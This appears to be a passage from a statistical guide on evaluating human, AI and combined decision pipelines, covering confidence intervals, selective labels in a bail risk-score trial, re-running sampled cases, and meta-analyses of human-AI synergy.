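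In the running example, suppose again that exactly one of the mixture and the AI is right on 16% of cases. With 1,000 cases, the mixture's three-point shortfall has a 95% interval from −5.5 to −0.5 points, so the AI is clearly better. With 100 cases and the same percentages, the interval runs from −10.8 to +4.8. An evaluator who concluded from this that the two were equally accurate could keep a pipeline that makes 25% more errors than the AI.

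In melanoma diagnosis, for example, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in balanced accuracy between AI with and without explanations (p = 0.34), but their figures imply a 95% interval from about −1 to +3 points. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, reported a significant gain of 2.8 points from explanations. The two results are compatible because the first study's interval includes a gain of that size.

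In the X-ray experiment, the gain from AI was clear when radiologists lacked the patient's history and unclear when they had it. This doesn't show that AI helps only without the history. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the effects differ, so the evaluator has to test the difference directly. Here, the gains with and without the history differ by less than their combined standard error in both pairs of settings.

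An evaluator can use an equivalence test to show that two pipelines perform about equally well. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes it as a way to test whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. As in a non-inferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, but here the margin applies in both directions, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must fall inside it. A test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval.

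A hospital might consider any difference in Brier reward below 0.01 unimportant. In the X-ray setting with random order and patient history, the gain over clinicians is not statistically significant, and its 90% interval runs from −0.003 to +0.008. The hospital could conclude that the AI made no important difference there. Where the AI always came second and radiologists had the history, the gain is also not statistically significant, but the interval runs from −0.002 to +0.023, so the hospital could not rule out an important gain.

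The Nairobi study leaves similar uncertainty about patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Korom and colleagues report that they did not detect a significant difference. Even with all 15,252 patients who answered the calls, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1 percentage points fewer with the tool to 0.1 points more. The tool may have made no difference to how patients felt, or it may have reduced the number not feeling better by about a quarter.

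## How can pipelines be compared when outcomes or baselines are missing?

To score a decision, an evaluator needs to know the right answer, and sometimes the decision itself makes that impossible to find out. For example, a judge may let an arrested person go home on a promise to return to court, or may require them to deposit money first (cash bail). If the judge releases the person without bail, the court later learns whether the police arrested them again, but if the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it.

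This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether the outcome needed to judge it is observed. Lenders face it too, since they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It also affected the Danish mammography study, where women flagged only by the AI had no biopsy at the time.

An evaluator can't just leave out the cases with missing outcomes. Judges tend to require bail from people they consider risky, often for reasons that don't appear in the data. Imai (2025), in slides for the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, mentions the police officer's affidavit and what a defence lawyer says about the person's family and job. The people released without bail therefore differ from those who have to post it, and an AI's accuracy on them doesn't show how accurate it would be for everyone.

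### Providing the advice at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that an experiment can solve part of the problem. The judge sees the AI's recommendation before deciding in a random half of cases, and decides without it in the rest. Because a person makes every decision, a court can run the experiment even where the law wouldn't let software decide.

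They define the right answer by the baseline potential outcome, which is what the person would do if released without bail, whatever the judge actually decided. This gives the usual four cells, but the court can count only two of them:

| | Would not be rearrested if released | Would be rearrested if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without bail | True negative (counted) | False negative (counted) |
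| Judge requires cash bail | False positive (unknown) | True positive (unknown) |

For the bottom row, the court knows only the total. A false positive here is an unnecessary demand for bail, and a false negative is a release followed by a rearrest. People disagree about which is worse, so the framework includes a loss ratio, ℓ:

loss = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

With ℓ = 1, the loss is the ordinary error rate. With ℓ = 2, an unnecessary demand for bail counts twice as much as a release followed by a rearrest.

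The method relies on three main conditions. First, chance decides which cases get the advice. Second, the advice affects what the arrested person does only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a judge told someone about their risk score and this changed their behaviour. Third, advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in other cases. The method's main advantage is that researchers don't have to assume they have recorded everything the judge considered. They can also apply it without an experiment if they assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, it was effectively random which ones got the advice.

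### Why the difference is known although the error rates are not

Suppose the court has these results, per 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released, not rearrested | 560 | 550 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |

False negatives fall by 10. The change in false positives seems impossible to calculate, because nobody knows how many of the 300 or the 320 needed bail. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. Each group therefore contains the same number of people who would avoid rearrest if released. The judge either releases such a person (a true negative) or requires bail (a false positive), so these two cells add up to the same total in both groups:

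560 + false positives without advice = 550 + false positives with advice

False positives must therefore rise by 10. In general, the change in false positives is the change in true negatives with its sign reversed:

FP(with) − FP(without) = −[TN(with) − TN(without)]

In this example, the advice makes the judges stricter. Per 1,000 cases, they make 10 fewer false negatives and 10 more false positives, so total error stays the same. The loss changes by −10 + 10ℓ, where ℓ is the loss ratio, so the advice reduces the loss if ℓ is below 1 and increases it if ℓ is above 1.

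The error rates remain unknown. If 800 people in each group would avoid rearrest, judges make 240 false positives without advice and 250 with it, and the error rate is 38% in both groups. If only 600 would, judges make 40 and 50 false positives, and the error rate is 18% in both groups. Given only the counts in the table, the error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, but it must be the same in both groups.

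An evaluator can therefore only report a tool's effect on errors in percentage points, not as a percentage reduction. A tool that prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases would reduce errors by 14% if judges made 140 without it, but by less than 5% if they made 440.

### Why an AI-only pipeline can only be given a range

The AI never decides alone in this experiment, but an evaluator can work out what it would recommend in every case and compare that with what the judges decided. When the AI and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

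Suppose the AI recommends cash bail for 200 of the 700 people whom judges released without advice. The court knows that the police rearrested 60 of them and not the other 140. The AI would have been right about the 60 and wrong about the 140, which is 80 more errors than the judges made on these cases.

Suppose the AI also recommends release for 100 of the 300 people from whom judges required bail. Nobody knows how many of these 100 would have been rearrested. The AI makes 100 fewer errors than the judges on these cases if none would have been, and 100 more if all would have been. Over all 1,000 cases, the AI alone therefore makes between 20 fewer errors and 180 more than the judges.

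Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not narrow if we collected more cases of the same kind.

The group with advice can narrow the range. In the example, the AI recommends release for 600 people in each group. Without advice, judges release 500 of them, of whom 80 are rearrested and 420 are not. With advice, they release 540, of whom 90 are rearrested and 450 are not. Because the groups are alike, at least 90 of the 600 in each group would be rearrested if released, and at least 450 would not. So 10 to 70 of the 100 people held on bail without advice would have been rearrested, and the AI makes between 0 and 120 more errors than judges alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that their range is the narrowest the data allow without further assumptions.

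To get a single number, an evaluator has to assume something about the missing outcomes. In bail decisions, a common assumption is that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single number under this assumption, provided that judges release some people with each combination of those characteristics. When judges may have seen information that the algorithm lacks, the paper offers only a partial answer.

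The assumption can greatly affect the comparison. In the example, 16% of the people whom both the AI and the unadvised judges would release are rearrested. If the rate were the same among the 100 held on bail, the AI would make 12 more errors per 1,000 cases than the judges. But if the judges required bail because of information the AI didn't have, such as a threat to a witness, the rate might be 50%, and the AI would make 80 more errors.

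Another approach uses differences in leniency between judges. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers can observe outcomes for people whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have held. Outcomes remain unknown for people whom even the most lenient judge would hold.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to 2019. The county's court commissioners, whom the paper calls judges, saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of first hearings. The PSA uses points based on a person's age, current charges and criminal record to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime or be arrested for a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

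The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the main outcome is arrest for a new crime, which occurred in 25% of them. The PSA was stricter than the judges, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges who didn't see it required bail in 25%. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw the score and 69.9% when they didn't. The score therefore influenced some decisions, although judges required bail about as often with it as without it.

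Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the numbers behind the paper's charts. The table shows the difference from judges without the score, in percentage points of all cases:

| | False negatives | False positives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with the score (95% confidence interval) | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
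| The score alone (range due to missing outcomes) | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |

Judges made slightly more errors of both kinds when they had the score, but all three differences could be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues correctly conclude that the score did not significantly improve decisions. Their description of the error rate as unchanged is too strong, because the data rule out a reduction of more than about three points but not an increase of 11.

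The results for the score alone look worse, but the ranges in the bottom row leave out sampling error. The increase in false positives is statistically significant even at the low end of its range, but the increase in total error is not, so it is unclear whether the score alone makes more errors than judges do. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge worsens classification performance, but the PSA evidence clearly supports this only for unnecessary bail.

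Judges alone are better than the score alone, at the usual level of significance, if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest. At lower loss ratios, the comparison is unresolved. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found no evidence at any of them that the score alone was better. For white people and for women, they could not establish which was better at any ratio.

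The threshold also depends on the outcome. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that judges alone are better at ratios of 1.63 and above when the outcome is a missed court date, and at 0.35 and above when it is an arrest for violent crime. Only about 5% of cases led to an arrest for violent crime, so most demands for bail count as unnecessary by that measure, which puts the stricter pipeline at a disadvantage.

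The error rate of the score alone was somewhere between 1.6 percentage points lower and 10.4 points higher than that of judges who had the score. The data therefore can't show which is more accurate, even before allowing for sampling error.

The trial shows how much a second group can help. In 9.4% of all the cases without the score, the PSA recommended release but the judge required bail. If only the cases without the score had been used, the range for total error would have been about 19 points wide. Using both groups and the recorded characteristics of each case narrowed it to 12 points.

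### A language model as the judge

Researchers can use the same data to test an AI system that was not part of the trial, as long as they can compute its decision for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of a missed court date and new crime. Llama 3 produced substantially more false positives than judges overall and in every subgroup. Its share of false negatives generally did not differ significantly from the judges'.

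This is a weak test of what a language model could do. Llama 3 saw only 12 facts about each person, while judges could also consider the affidavit and the lawyers' arguments. The prompt included no instructions on how to weigh the two kinds of error, so the model was strict partly because of how the prompt happened to be worded. A different prompt might have made it more lenient, with fewer false positives and more false negatives. A court could test a current model without running a new trial, because the data from this one are public.

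### Showing the advice only in some cases

A tool that doesn't help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA, considering only rules that change in one direction as the risk ratings rise. The best rule showed it only when the ratings for missed court dates and new crime were fairly high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. That rule would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

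That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the rule and estimated its benefit on the same cases. A rule for when judges should simply follow the PSA improved the worst-case result even less, by 0.4 points.

### Limits of the bail analysis

The analysis published in 2025 uses interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, although the final report, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), went to the county in January 2024. Shin adds that the interim data include only half of the follow-up period and are meant to illustrate the method, not to support conclusions about the PSA. The table's intervals treat the cases, but not the judges, as a random sample. They therefore describe decisions by Dane County's commissioners, and judges elsewhere might use the score differently.

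A deeper limitation is that the framework is based only on what people would do if released without bail. It classifies requiring bail as the correct decision for anyone who would be rearrested after such a release, even though some of these people would pay bail, go home and be rearrested anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier framework that distinguishes people who would be rearrested only if released without bail from those who would be rearrested either way, but it needs stronger assumptions.

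Rearrest is also an imperfect reference standard for crime. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and the police arrest others who are innocent. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, rearrest data will make its residents look riskier than they are.

The condition that advice in one case doesn't affect other cases may also fail. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all hearings could learn how it treats a pending charge and apply the same reasoning in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of the score, whether good or bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to make the condition more plausible, and they cite earlier evidence from the trial that is consistent with it. The problem could be larger with a tool that people use every day for years. *Evaluating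 Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people are repeatedly exposed to an algorithm.

### Re-running a sample of cases

An organisation that already uses a mixed pipeline may know every outcome and still have no baseline. If all of a company's engineers work with a coding agent, its records show how well the engineers and the agent do together, but not how well either would do alone. Records from before the agent was introduced allow only a before-and-after comparison, which has the weaknesses of any historical control.

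Khosravi and Huo suggest re-running a random sample of cases. For example, an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's work might redo one task without AI, while the agent redoes another without supervision. Each case has one probability of a human-only re-run and another of an AI-only re-run. The two draws are separate, so a case may get both re-runs, one or neither.

The probabilities can vary between cases, as long as the organisation records them and weights the results accordingly. In the running example, people alone get 90% of 500 routine cases right and 70% of the 500 others. Suppose the organisation re-runs 10% of the routine cases and 50% of the others without AI:

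| | Cases | Re-run | Right when re-run | Weight | Estimated right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| Other | 500 | 250 | 175 | 2 | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 220 | | 800 |

Each case's weight is one divided by its probability of being re-run, so each re-run routine case stands for 10 cases and every other re-run case stands for two. The weighted estimate is 80%, which is correct. The raw score on the re-run cases is 220 out of 300, or 73%. An evaluator who used the raw score as the baseline would report a gain over people of nearly 12 points instead of five.

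Every kind of case needs some chance of being re-run by people alone, including cases that seem to have gone well. Re-running only the cases the mixed pipeline got wrong would bias the comparison against it, because people alone can't do worse than it on those cases.

Khosravi and Huo reduce the noise in the estimate by predicting how the baseline would do on each case, then correcting the predictions with the re-runs. For each case:

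estimated gain = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m)

Here T is the mixed pipeline's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), m is the baseline's predicted result, and q is the probability of a re-run. R is 1 if the case is re-run and 0 if not, and Y is the re-run's result. Suppose the mixed pipeline got a case right, the prediction for people alone is 0.9 and q is 0.2. Without a re-run, the estimated gain is 0.1. If a re-run shows that people get the case wrong, the estimate is 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.6, and if they get it right, it is 0.1 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.4.

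An estimate of 4.6 makes no sense for a single case, but the average over many cases is right even when the predictions are poor. If people get 80% of such cases right, rather than the predicted 90%, the estimates still average 0.2, which is the true gain. Better predictions only make the average less noisy.

### Spending more on the harder comparison

Re-runs cost money, especially those that need experts. In the chest X-ray study that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, radiologists took 176 seconds to read a case without AI and 117 seconds with it. Evaluators with a fixed budget must decide how to divide it between re-runs with people alone and re-runs with the AI alone.

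A mixed pipeline has to beat both baselines to be worth keeping, so extra evidence about a comparison that is already clear achieves little. The number of cases a comparison needs is proportional to

variance of the estimated gain / (true gain − required gain)²

If no minimum gain is required and the variances are equal, confirming a gain of one point takes 25 times as many cases as confirming a gain of five. Khosravi and Huo's rule, TEAM-DESIGN, divides the budget to make the harder comparison as easy as possible. Within that comparison, it favours cases where the baseline's result is hard to predict and a re-run costs little. The probability of a re-run varies inversely with the square root of its cost, so a re-run that costs four times as much as an otherwise similar one is half as likely.

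The rule requires estimates of both gains to determine which comparison is harder. The organisation gets these from a pilot, in which it runs all three pipelines on a separate set of cases. A misleading pilot wastes money but doesn't invalidate the final result, because the weights still match the probabilities actually used. Khosravi and Huo tested this by deliberately swapping the pilot's findings between two types of case. In a simulation where the mixture was no better than people, their method falsely showed the mixture beating both baselines 3.7% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

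They compared their rule with Neyman allocation, a standard method that considers how predictable each result is and what a re-run costs, but not how close each comparison is. They also tried dividing the budget evenly. The table shows how often each method correctly concluded that the mixture beat both baselines in 20,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 cases:

| Simulation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Even division |
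|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both comparisons similarly hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Human re-runs cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

In the top row, the mixture's true advantage was four points over people and 16 points over the AI. TEAM-DESIGN put more of the budget into the comparison with people and confirmed both gains 12 percentage points more often than Neyman allocation did. In the middle row, the true advantage was four points over each, so there was no easy comparison to take budget from. All three methods did worse there, and TEAM-DESIGN did the worst of the three.

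Its loss seems to come from noise in the pilot. When two gains are equal, a small pilot will usually make one look smaller by chance, and the rule then allocates too much to that one. A version given the true gains reached 44.3% in the middle row, about the same as Neyman allocation. An organisation that expects both gains to be similar should therefore use a standard method.

The advantage also depends on the number of cases evaluated. When one comparison was much harder than the others and there were 1,000 cases instead of 3,000, TEAM-DESIGN and Neyman allocation both succeeded about 30% of the time. With 10,000 cases, both succeeded at least 97% of the time.

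These figures leave out the pilot, which ran 500 cases once with people alone and once with the AI alone, for a total of 1,000 re-runs. The main evaluation in the top two rows used only about 1,200. An even split needs no pilot to set its probabilities, so an organisation could use those 1,000 re-runs to enlarge the main evaluation instead. In a simpler simulation, where the pilot used a tenth of the budget, TEAM-DESIGN still succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an even split, but in that simulation one gain was five times the other.

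Dividing the budget well cannot make up for a study that is too small. Khosravi and Huo ran a simulation based on real chest X-ray readings, with the averages shifted so that the gain over the AI was 0.01 on the Brier reward. With a fifth of the full budget, the typical error in estimating this gain was 0.0104 with TEAM-DESIGN and 0.0157 with Neyman allocation. Even the smaller error is about as large as the gain. When they re-ran every case, they could still confirm both gains only 9% of the time.

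### When a re-run can't supply the outcome

Re-running works well for X-rays and code because the correct answer doesn't depend on who decides. The same panel diagnosis or software test can score both the first attempt and the second. But the people doing the re-runs may try less hard than usual or be out of practice, as in other tests of unaided work.

Re-running a bail case would show only what a second judge would decide. If that judge, reading the file without the risk score, released someone whom the first judge had held, nobody would know whether that person would have been rearrested. A court that already uses a risk score could instead withhold it in a random share of new cases, as Dane County did. The court would then see the real consequences of decisions made without the score, and could calculate the difference in error between judges with and without it. It could still estimate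 only a range for the error of the score used alone.

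## Can accuracy figures from different domains be compared?

Raw accuracy figures from different domains can't be compared directly, even when each comes from a careful study. In one domain a useless rule can be more than 98% accurate, while in another a method that is right 31% of the time can be the best available.

Breast screening is an example of the first. Suppose 0.8% of the women screened have cancer. A rule that cleared all of them, without anyone looking at a mammogram, would be right 99.2% of the time. A screen with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, the figures for the AI group in Sweden's MASAI trial, would be right less often:

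0.008 × 80.5% + 0.992 × 98.5% = 98.4%

Among 10,000 women, the screen finds 64 of the 80 cancers and raises 149 false alarms, so it makes about 165 errors and is 98.4% accurate. A rule that calls every woman cancer-free finds no cancers but makes only 80 errors, so it is 99.2% accurate. In a court where a quarter of defendants would be rearrested if released, the equivalent rule, releasing everyone, is right only 75% of the time. A pipeline with 80% accuracy in that court is therefore more accurate than the rule it should be compared with, even though its accuracy is well below the screen's.

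Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 89.5% for the screen and 50% for the rule. It removes the direct effect of prevalence, but it also changes how much each error counts. At a prevalence of 0.8%, one missed cancer lowers balanced accuracy as much as 124 false alarms do, while at 25%, one missed case lowers it as much as three false alarms do. The same balanced accuracy in two domains may therefore reflect very different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms.

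### Answers, labels and costs

The number of possible answers also affects the score. Random guessing averages 50% with two options, 20% with five and 11% with nine. The physicians who averaged 65.9% on nine kinds of skin lesion were therefore about 55 points above chance, while the people who averaged 60.6% on two-option questions about details in pictures were only about 11 points above it.

Random guessing can be too low a baseline when one answer is much more common than the others. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reproduces results from a 1941 study by Wittman. Psychiatrists and a 30-item rating scale predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, choosing from five outcomes that ranged from remission to no improvement. The published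 percentages imply that the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The psychiatrists' figure is more than twice the 20% expected from guessing, but 139 of the patients did not improve, so predicting no improvement for everyone would have been right for 41%.

Errors in the reference standard lower most scores and also shrink gains. Suppose a yes-or-no label is wrong in a share e of cases, at random. A pipeline whose true accuracy is a will seem to score

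a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

because it gets credit when it and the label are both right and when they are both wrong. In the running example, people are right in 80% of cases and the mixture in 85%. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, they will seem to score 74% and 78%, so the gain falls from five points to four. If a fifth are wrong, it falls to three. A three-point gain measured against a panel's opinion could therefore reflect the same improvement as a five-point gain measured against biopsies. Real labelling errors are rarely random, though. A panel of radiologists probably makes some of the same mistakes as the radiologists in the study, which would flatter the people.

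Accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious errors are. A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues argued that organisations keep people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Suppose an AI alone makes ten errors per 1,000 cases, nine costing $100 and one costing $100,000, while a mixed pipeline makes 20 errors costing $100 each. The AI is one percentage point more accurate, but its errors cost $100,900, compared with $2,000 for the mixed pipeline.

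The published meta-analysis accepts the point and suggests measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error. But that is a reason to choose a mixed pipeline only if people catch the rare errors, and most experiments are too small to show whether they do. A pipeline that makes no serious errors in 500 cases could still have a true serious-error rate of 0.6%.

Many studies measure accuracy on far fewer than 500 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments used as many as 500 images and others as few as 15. If the true accuracy is 80%, the choice of images alone produces a standard error of 1.8 percentage points with 500 images and 10.3 with 15. A ten-point difference between two domains could easily be due to chance if one of the scores comes from 15 images.

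### How a better pipeline can get a worse total

Mixing domains can even reverse a comparison. Suppose people score 95% in domain A and 60% in the harder domain B, while a mixture of people and AI scores 97% in A and 66% in B. The mixture is better in both. But suppose 90% of the cases given to people come from A and 90% of those given to the mixture come from B:

| | Domain A | Domain B | Total on its own cases | Total on half A, half B |
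|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Mixture | 97% | 66% | 69.1% | 81.5% |

The mixed pipeline seems to be 22 points worse. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It could happen in a literature review that compared the average of all the human-only scores it found with the average of all the mixed scores, if the studies with human-only scores covered easier work.

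The reviewer can avoid this by comparing the pipelines within each domain and then giving both the same mix of cases. The overall gain still depends on that mix. The mixed pipeline gains 4 points when half of the cases come from each domain, 2.4 when 90% come from A, and 5.6 when 90% come from B.

It isn't clear which domain benefits more from the mixture. Accuracy rises by six percentage points in B and two in A, but the mixture removes 40% of the errors in A and only 15% of those in B.

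### Medicine and coding

In the six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, the model alone did best, clinicians with AI came second and clinicians alone came last. They contrast this with CentaurEval, the coding benchmark by Luo and colleagues, where people with AI did best and the AI alone solved almost nothing. This contrast does not by itself show that teamwork with AI suits programming better than medicine.

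The comparison doesn't support that. The clinical models were better than the clinicians, whereas Luo and colleagues kept only types of task on which AI alone nearly always failed. They acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. Their AI-only score comes from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. A stronger agent might solve many of the tasks alone, and the results could then resemble the clinical ones even though programming had not changed.

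The scoring differs too. Khosravi and Huo scored probability estimates, which can earn partial credit. To solve a CentaurEval task, a program had to pass every test, including checks on its speed and memory use, and people had 60 minutes to write it. Luo and colleagues also report the average share of tests passed:

| | Tasks solved completely | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 19.2% |
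| People alone | 18.89% | 33.5% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 50.3% |

People with AI did 46 times as well as the AI alone by the strict measure and 2.6 times as well by the lenient one. The AI's score also rose to 2.89% when a researcher fixed procedural failures without helping with the programming.

Difficulty also varies within the benchmark. People alone solved 36.7% of the easy tasks but only 6.7% of the hard ones, so the 18.89% figure applies only to this set of tasks and doesn't measure how well people program in general. The participants were also students and recent graduates rather than a sample of professional programmers.

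These percentages come from small samples. Each of the 45 participants tried two tasks with AI and two without, so the success rates of 31.11% with AI and 18.89% without represent 28 and 17 successes in 90 attempts each. The 95% intervals overlap (22.5% to 41.3% with AI, 12.1% to 28.2% without), but the same people worked under both conditions, and a paired test shows a clear gain (p = 0.007). With AI, participants had two more successes on the easy tasks, four more on the medium ones and five more on the hard ones. Luo and colleagues say that the advantage was most pronounced on the hardest tasks, but with only 30 attempts per condition at each difficulty level, chance could easily explain that pattern.

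### Subtract first, then average

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can avoid the reversal by calculating the difference in accuracy between people and the mixed pipeline within each study before averaging. If both are tested on similar cases against the same reference standard, an unusually easy test raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect.

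Because studies use different scales, researchers usually pool standardised effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, a version that corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. The studies still aren't fully comparable, because a standardised gain depends partly on who took part and how long the test was, as in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues.

Riedl and Weidmann handle differences in difficulty another way, with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is and how able each person is. They use it to estimate how much each AI adds. The model lets them compare people who answered different questions, if the sets of questions overlap enough. It can't put bail decisions and mammograms on one scale, because no group of people has judged both.

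For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Human-AI combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.39 to −0.07).

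The first figure may be too high, because less precise results tended to show larger gains over people. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with the better source showed no such pattern, but it may make the mixed pipeline look slightly worse than it is, because choosing the better source from the same results tends to inflate that source's score.

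Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of the studies associated with larger or smaller effects:

| Type of result | Combination minus the better single source | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
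| Subtasks divided in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks was still statistically significant. The last row is based on only three experiments. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

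Results differ most between studies where people did better alone and studies where the AI did better alone. CentaurEval and the clinical settings both fit this pattern, so the relative strength of people and AI may explain their results better than domain does.

The shortfall of 0.54 doesn't mean that the AI was little help. In the same group of results, people with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than people alone. Adding the two figures suggests that the AI was about 1.3 standard deviations ahead of people, and that people with AI made up more than half of that. (This is only approximate, because the two effect sizes don't use exactly the same standard deviation.)

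### Why the average doesn't predict a new domain

The experiments had very different results, so a hospital or software company can't assume it would see a loss the size of the average, −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7%, which means that sampling error explains very little of the variation between effect sizes.

The published interval for the average effect, −0.39 to −0.07, gives a rough idea of how much effects vary between experiments, which I² doesn't measure. The interval implies a standard error of 0.08. With 106 experiments of similar weight, this corresponds to a standard deviation between experiments of about 0.08 × √106, or 0.8. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with that spread, 95% of them lie between about −1.8 and +1.4, and nearly four in ten are above zero. The published interval is much narrower because it describes only the uncertainty in the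 average.

Removing any single effect size, experiment or paper left the average between −0.28 and −0.19, so no single study drives the result. But this stability does not help predict the next study's result. Even within one study, by Cabrera and colleagues, the same interface and an equally accurate AI produced synergy with pictures of birds but not with hotel reviews.

The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. A simple weighted average of +0.46 and −0.54 comes to −0.23 if about 31% of the weight goes to results where people alone did better than AI alone. If that share were 60%, the average would be +0.06, even with the same effect within each group. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and the experiments may not resemble how organisations use AI.

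The period matters as well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. People and AI may have started to work together better, or researchers may have moved on to different tasks.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues suspected that the design of the experiments made synergy unlikely, so they went back to the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session, 30 trials (the median) and no practice. Participants usually weren't told the right answer after each case, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

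Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, but these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Compared with the better single source, the results were:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The evidence that feedback helps is weak across all studies but stronger in those where the AI also explained its answers. This makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who can learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes. The same reason might account for the earlier finding that explanations made no difference on average.

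However, the cell with both feedback and explanations contains only 24 effect sizes, and no study randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. When Berger and colleagues checked the moderators from the original meta-analysis one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals to go on.

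Even if feedback helps in experiments, the benefit may not carry over to every workplace. A programmer who runs a test sees the result within minutes. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer two years later or never, and a judge never learns what a detained person would have done if released. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

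The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. AI agents search for new papers, screen them and extract the numbers, so the results update as studies appear. The October version includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

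| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over people | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Difference from the better single source | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

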